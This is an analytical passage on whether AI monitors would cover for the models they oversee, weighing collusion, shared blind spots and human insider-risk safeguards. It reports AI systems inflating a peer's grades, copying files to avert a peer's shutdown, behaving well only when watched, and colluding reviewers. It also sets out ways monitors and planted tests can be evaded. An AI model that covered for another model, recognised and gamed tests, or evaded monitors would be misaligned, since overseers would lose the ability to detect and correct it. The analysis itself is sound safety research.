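Among the results here from models that nobody trained to collude, the inflated marks come closest to collusion by a monitor. The grader was supposed to check another agent's work, and it helped that agent by reporting a failure as a pass. But it was hiding poor work rather than misconduct. A model that inflates marks might still report misconduct, and the experiment doesn't test whether it would.

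Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, refused certain tasks because they considered shutting down the other agent unethical. An open refusal may keep that agent running for a while, but it isn't collusion, because the people in charge know that nobody has done the check.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiments with five of the eight models. It retested only the effects that had been statistically significant, and most went in the same direction as before. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues then reran that model with their own unchanged setup and also got different results. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. If so, a test of a monitor can go out of date without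 the monitor's user knowing.

The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, there was no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, and makes the behaviour look more like general leniency towards colleagues. An employer would still get false scores, and a model that spares anyone facing dismissal would also be bad at checking people.

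It is less clear whether the graders knew that their marks were false. The replication found that two Kimi models usually recognised in their written reasoning that they were going against their instructions, and gave reasons for going ahead. Kimi K2.5 did so in 99% of the records that showed misbehaviour. But that analysis seems to concern models that moved another agent's files, so it provides little evidence about inflated marks. Another limitation is that a small AI model sorted the records and extracted the scores, with only limited checking by people.

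Model size and extra reasoning had mixed effects. In one model family, the smaller models generally protected their peers more than the larger ones did. More reasoning increased file copying in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The replication also followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of protective behaviour fell only slightly, from 16.3 to 15.1 percentage points. Copying files to save the other agent fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, but behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who measured only the copying would have concluded that training had removed most of the problem.

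## Whether an AI monitor would cover for the model it watches

The graders that inflated a colleague's marks were hiding poor work. Hiding sabotage would be far more serious, and developers increasingly rely on AI monitors not to hide it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent (one of the most capable available) to monitor another. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor the new model. It said these models could in principle cooperate to hide evidence against the new one, but considered this unlikely.

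The case for worrying about it has five premises:

1. If the working model is disloyal, a monitor with the same weights or similar training probably is too.
2. The monitor recognises the misconduct.
3. The monitor wants the misconduct to succeed.
4. The monitor stays silent although the two have had no chance to agree on it.
5. No test or other check exposes either of them.

The working model is the one whose actions the monitor reads. Its weights are the internal numbers set in training. A disloyal model is one that is scheming.

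### Spies among employees, copies of a model

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares spies among an AI company's employees with models that scheme. It is very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies, so a spy whose work goes to a randomly chosen colleague will probably get an honest reviewer. Having a copy of the same model review a scheming model's work doesn't offer this protection, because a model that schemes in one setting may well scheme in another. Redwood Research thinks the same could hold for a version with somewhat different training.

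In the earlier example of an agency with ten spies among 1,000 staff, a spy's randomly assigned reviewer was another spy less than 1% of the time. Suppose the agency replaces its staff with 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being disloyal. The average number of disloyal workers is still ten, but now there is a 99% chance that none are disloyal and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are, including every reviewer.

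Redwood Research thinks spies are a more likely problem than scheming models. It gives roughly 80% to the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology and 25% to the argument that models will scheme, and says both figures are guesses. If each problem arose, it would worry more about the models. It adds that a company relying heavily on untrusted models might eliminate spying but create a huge risk of scheming.

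Two copies of a model can still differ in loyalty if loyalty depends on the situation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment, which broadly means behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* paraphrases the pervasive kind as occurring across a broad range of inputs, and the context-dependent kind as occurring only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For example, an agent might cheat only when it is stuck on an impossible task. Its monitor isn't stuck and has different instructions, so it may well report the cheating.

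How reassuring this is depends on the trigger. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, and a monitor could reach the same conclusion. Anderson worries that when many agents work in the same company's code, something in it could make them all go wrong at once, even if none of them has a secret long-term aim. It is unclear whether this could spread to monitors, but a monitor reads much of the same material.

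### What the monitor recognises

A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches is equally capable, which is the best reason to expect it to recognise misconduct. But it has only the same weights and a record of what the other copy did. If that record contains a false, innocent explanation for a harmful change, even an honest monitor may believe it.

Models may also be lenient about their own work without trying to hide anything. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged actions they believed they had taken as safer and more correct than identical actions with a neutral label. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action and weaker when another model or a person had. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against letting an agent approve its own next step than against having a separate instance read its record.

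Some newer Claude models seem to have almost stopped favouring work labelled as Claude's. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. The older Haiku 4.5 measurably did, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This rules out a crude bias, but a monitor that ignores labels could still make the same mistakes as the model it watches.

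A monitor that doesn't recognise misconduct can't collude in it, but the misconduct still gets through. Oversight can therefore fail through shared blind spots alone, even if the monitor isn't inclined to cover for the model it watches and would pass any test of its honesty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working model is disloyal and its monitor fails to recognise 20% of its misconduct. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that the monitor is disloyal too, a 30% chance that a disloyal monitor wants the misconduct to succeed, and a 50% chance that it then stays silent. Collusion lets through 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 11% of the misconduct, while blind spots let through 20%. If a better monitor fails to recognise only 2%, with the other numbers unchanged, collusion lets through about 13% and blind spots 2%. A more capable monitor makes fewer honest mistakes, but if it is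 disloyal, it also recognises more misconduct that it can hide.

AI monitors sometimes miss evidence through ordinary error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The company used a model to find the relevant test records, but the model missed a set of them, including one that contained a fourth break-in. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model was protecting anyone.

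### Whose success the monitor wants

Two models with identical weights can have opposing interests. Suppose each copy cares only about its own score, and the monitor's score rises when it catches cheating. If the working model cheats to raise its score, the monitor will report it to raise its own.

It would be different if both copies wanted the same outcome and didn't care which of them brought it about. Most of the schemes that concern Redwood Research are of this kind. A model might try to copy its weights out of the company, help AI systems seize power, or give its successor its own goals. If one copy succeeds, every copy with that aim gets what it wanted, just as two supporters of a political party both get their way if either stuffs the ballot box.

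There is little evidence that current models have such an aim. The closest example is the models that protected a colleague from shutdown, but some of them protected a human colleague just as readily. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get answers to a test. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on one model worked on mathematical problems. Some spread a way of cheating, while others checked suspicious proofs, warned their colleagues and filed complaints. Having the same weights evidently didn't determine whether an agent spread the cheating or opposed it.

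The desire for reward can still lead a monitor and the model it watches to collude if they are rewarded together. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a Polish newspaper report, describes a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents reviewed each other's work for shared points. In 66% of rounds, both agents approved work they should have rejected under the rules. The work was usually correct, so they were skipping a required check rather than hiding damage. A developer can remove this motive by never letting a monitor's score depend on the success of the model it watches.

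### Silence without an agreement

A monitor usually acts last. It reads the record and either reports the misconduct or doesn't, so it needs no agreement with anyone. The working model takes the risk because it must act first, when the monitor's response is still uncertain. If success is worth 1 to the working model and exposure is worth −9, misconduct is worthwhile only if it puts the chance of the monitor staying silent above 90%.

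A model monitored by a copy of itself is better placed than most conspirators to predict what its partner will do, since it can ask itself what it would do as the monitor. Redwood Research thinks scheming models could plausibly coordinate through Schelling's focal points because they are all AIs. It also worries that models may have an unmeasured ability to coordinate without communicating. In the Stanford and Georgia Tech study, pairs running on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly came to break the rules without discussing it. But those pairs did ten tasks together and could see the points they were losing. A deployed model may encounter its monitor only once, and may not know which model the monitor is or what instructions it has.

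The monitor also takes a risk by covering for the model if its developer sometimes plants misconduct as a test. A disloyal monitor loses nothing by reporting a planted case, but covering for one reveals its disloyalty. If it can't tell planted cases from real ones, it has to report both or risk exposure, and the working model can figure this out too.

### What tests and other checks can expose

Scheming models are in some ways easier to catch than spies, because a developer can control what each instance of a model sees, keep instances apart, and record what they write. Walker could drive to an embassy, meet his handlers abroad and talk things over with Whitworth in a restaurant. Redwood Research notes that a company's employees also have unmonitored hours in which to plan, look things up and prepare equipment, and that spies from different departments can meet.

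METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and got past the company's monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors have this advantage only as long as models plan in writing that the monitors can read, and AISI reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

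A developer can also test a model repeatedly, erasing its memory of each test and changing a detail before the next, which investigators can't do with a suspected spy. Catching one copy provides evidence about all the others, because they have the same weights. Researchers can run further experiments on a model they have caught, whereas a captured spy can refuse to talk about the rest of the ring and a government can deny everything.

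Catching one copy also creates a problem for the company. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out in *Control & Computer Security*, a recorded conversation with retired FBI agent Steve Kelly, that a company that suspects its model suspects all its "employees" and can hardly fire them all at once. The State Department had a small version of this problem when it replaced the whole guard detachment in Moscow. A company whose operations depend on one model would have a strong reason to find an innocent explanation for the model's behavior.

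Other differences favour the models. They take far more actions than any employee, so they have more ordinary work in which to hide a few harmful acts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may also recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. After Claude's break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

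Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably act more than once, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. This works if the monitor's chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. If each attempt has a 50% chance of getting past the monitor, ten in a row will get through only about once in 1,000 times. But a monitor that covers for the first attempt because it shares the model's aim will probably cover for the other nine.

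Detecting collusion might not have to depend on the monitor's report. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, a paper by Oxford researchers, compared the internal activity of several models at once, and in some tests this perfectly separated colluding agents from honest ones, according to Mediafax's *Studiu Oxford*. The experiments used smaller models and prepared scenarios.

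### Which human safeguards carry over

Two sources argue for adapting methods of managing human insiders to AI. Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, and measures taken afterwards, such as monitoring and confidential ways to report a colleague. Both have rough equivalents for AI, since an organisation can test a model before giving it access and monitor it afterwards. The later measures matter because most known human insiders turned against their organisation only after joining, and a model's behaviour can also change through an update, new data or tampering.

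In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Apollo Research asks the US government to apply its insider-risk programmes to models. It argues that official definitions are based on authorised access and resulting harm, whether or not the insider intended it, and that models now have access to classified networks and can cause the same kinds of harm. Yet most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes may not cover models. Apollo Research wants realistic tests before a model gets access, continuous monitoring, and clear grounds for taking access away. The case of Walker, who kept his clearance with forged papers, shows why a single check at the start is not enough.

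Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the gap in the rules looks real. Its claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is less convincing. The claim fits a single model doing a single job, but not an office where the worker, the supervisor and the auditor may all be copies of each other, because insider programmes rest on the assumption that most of the people around a suspect are loyal.

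**Monitors from other model families.** Martin and Mercer suggest having models from several vendors check each other, and compare this to relying on colleagues to notice an insider. Anderson also wants monitors from different families, but says this is unusual in practice. Among people, the safeguard works because a stranger has no friendship to protect and could lose a career by covering for an insider. The career incentive doesn't apply to a monitor from another developer, but such a monitor is less likely to have acquired the same secret aim in training as the model it watches.

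A monitor from a different model family may still make similar mistakes, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the others. Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same developer made more similar errors on exam questions. None of these studies measures loyalty, which may depend more than mistakes do on how a particular company trained its model. Using a monitor from a second family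 therefore probably protects better against collusion than against shared blind spots, though nobody has tested this.

Random assignment prevents a dishonest worker from choosing a friendly checker, and it works among people because most of the other checkers are honest. Choosing at random among copies of one model achieves nothing, but choosing among model families could help a good deal. Suppose a company picks each monitor at random from four families, and only the working model's own family would cover for it. If the other three always report, one act of sabotage has a 25% chance of getting through, which is still fairly good odds for a model that needs to act only once. Ten acts have only about one chance in a million of all getting through.

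**Planted tests.** Kelly explained that the FBI would not normally run a sting on an employee picked at random, because it needs grounds for suspicion, stings are expensive, and inducing someone to commit a crime they were not inclined to commit risks entrapment. Kelly noted that a model has no constitutional rights. Shlegeris added that a model does so much work that it resembles an employee who lives for a million years, so a company could justify spending 1,000 person-years on testing it.

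In people, planted tests also work through fear, because a guard who knows that some intruders are inspectors behaves better with all of them. Martin and Mercer apply deterrence only to outsiders who might tamper with an AI system. But tests could deter a scheming model even if it felt no fear, as long as it calculated that covering for a planted case would expose it. If it could recognise 19 out of 20 tests and behaved well in those, only about five in every 100 tests could catch it.

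Redwood Research thinks planted tests would be especially good at preventing a human spy and a scheming model from working together, because each would have to consider that the other might be a trap, and they have no private channel for finding out. It is less confident about two scheming models, because they may be able to coordinate through focal points.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview as a monitor in situations where a disloyal model might be tempted to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself, and saw nothing concerning. It acknowledged that the samples were small, that a model wrote the scenarios, which were probably not very realistic, and that Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. The result therefore depended largely on one Claude model's judgement of another.

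**Rewards for reporting.** People who report misconduct may get money or promotion, and Tirole's model gives a formula for how large the reward must be to outbid a bribe. An AI model's nearest equivalent is its training score, which developers can raise for accurate reports. This should work well on a monitor that cares only about its own score, but such a monitor had little reason to collude anyway. A monitor with a secret aim could report accurately throughout training to look loyal, then stop when an important case came along. Anderson warns that adding an AI grader can also pressure models to hide bad behaviour from the grader or collude with it.

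Leniency for the first to confess is even harder to apply to copies of an AI model. A thief who confesses can get immunity while the checker goes to prison, but a copy that confesses gives its developer a reason to retrain or withdraw every copy, including itself. The developer would therefore have to offer something else.

Some people report wrongdoing without a reward because their conscience tells them to. Developers try to train something similar into their models, and a few of the agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part or tried to stop others. Consciences vary in a large staff, so a conspirator can't be sure that the next person will keep quiet. Copies of one model vary less, so if one has learned to accept something it shouldn't, the others probably have too.

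**Human audit** is the only safeguard against insider collusion that needs no AI counterpart, because the auditors are still people with reputations to lose. It also provides Anthropic's best evidence against collusion. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading records of training and tests, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, word searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the AI graders had missed and no sign of deliberate tampering.

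There are too many records for people to read without AI's help. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, the agents had left about 1,300 long records and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models read them, and still doubted whether those models were telling the truth. In Anthropic's routine monitoring, as of April, Opus 4.6 and an automated filter picked out the roughly 50 records a week that researchers then read. If the monitor doesn't flag a record, researchers probably won't read it. Reading 50 random records instead would be a poor substitute, because it would have a 95% chance of finding misconduct only if about 6% of all records contained some.

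Auditors also need independence from the company. Kelly recommends keeping the team that looks for insiders somewhat separate from the security department, for the same reason that companies keep their audit committees separate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. An auditor who sees only what the client has written is in a weaker position than the engineers in Gujarat, who could measure the smoke at the factory.

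### What a safety case may claim

A safety case can understate the risk of undetected sabotage if it assumes that a monitor will catch real sabotage as often as it catches planted sabotage in tests. Suppose a developer believes there is a 2% chance that a model would attempt serious sabotage, and the monitor misses 5% of planted sabotage. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% risk of undetected sabotage. But if the monitor is closely related to the model and has a 50% chance of covering for it when it is disloyal, the monitor will let through 52.5% of real attempts, and the risk is just over 1%, about ten times higher. The tests would not reveal this if the monitor recognised them as tests.

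In a safety case, a developer should therefore count two related models as one layer of protection unless it shows that they are independent. In the example, the developer would have to claim 2% rather than 0.1%. The 2% figure is too pessimistic if the monitor is sometimes loyal, but it doesn't rely on a number that nobody has measured.

A second copy of a model does catch some errors, so the rule may seem too strict. The study of numerical estimates found that one model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around its average error on that question. A second reading by the same model can therefore correct a random slip, but not an error the model makes every time. A developer can reasonably claim credit for catching mistakes this way if it measures how often both models fail on the same cases, rather than multiplying their separate failure rates. Without separate evidence,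 it should claim no credit for a related monitor as a safeguard against disloyalty.

Anthropic's published reports use a more careful argument than simple multiplication. Its February 2026 risk report already had a section headed "Limited opportunity for collusion", and the April update included the tests and manual reviews described above. The August report has separate claims for pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic considers severe, unnoticed pervasive misalignment very unlikely there, but says that catastrophic harm from it would be only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A related monitor would be most likely to be disloyal too if the misalignment were pervasive. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, observes that Anthropic relies more on such misalignment not existing than on stopping the harm from it. Mowshowitz thinks even "somewhat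 likely" is too optimistic, because misalignment that escaped detection would probably escape mitigation too.

The August argument also relies heavily on models being bad at hiding things. If they are, finding no evidence of scheming is good evidence that they aren't scheming. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may be wrong about this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents had made the company less certain.

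According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic treats the good record of earlier Claude models as evidence about newer ones because it trained them in similar ways. This inference is sensible, but if the models are similar enough to support it, an older Claude model monitoring a newer one is not an independent check, because the same thing may have gone wrong in training both. The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Mowshowitz notes that the review criticised part of the assessment, which is somewhat reassuring, but the review can't count as an independent check either.

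Anderson's criticism is that a safety case showing only that models lack a consistent secret goal would not cover cases where many instances go wrong together because of something in their surroundings. Anderson considers this less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks AI companies underestimate it. A developer claiming two layers would therefore need evidence about both kinds of failure. For mistakes and shared triggers, it could run both models on the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together. For disloyalty, it would need a monitor that either has a different origin or is too limited to scheme effectively, and people to read a random sample of the records the monitor passed as clean.
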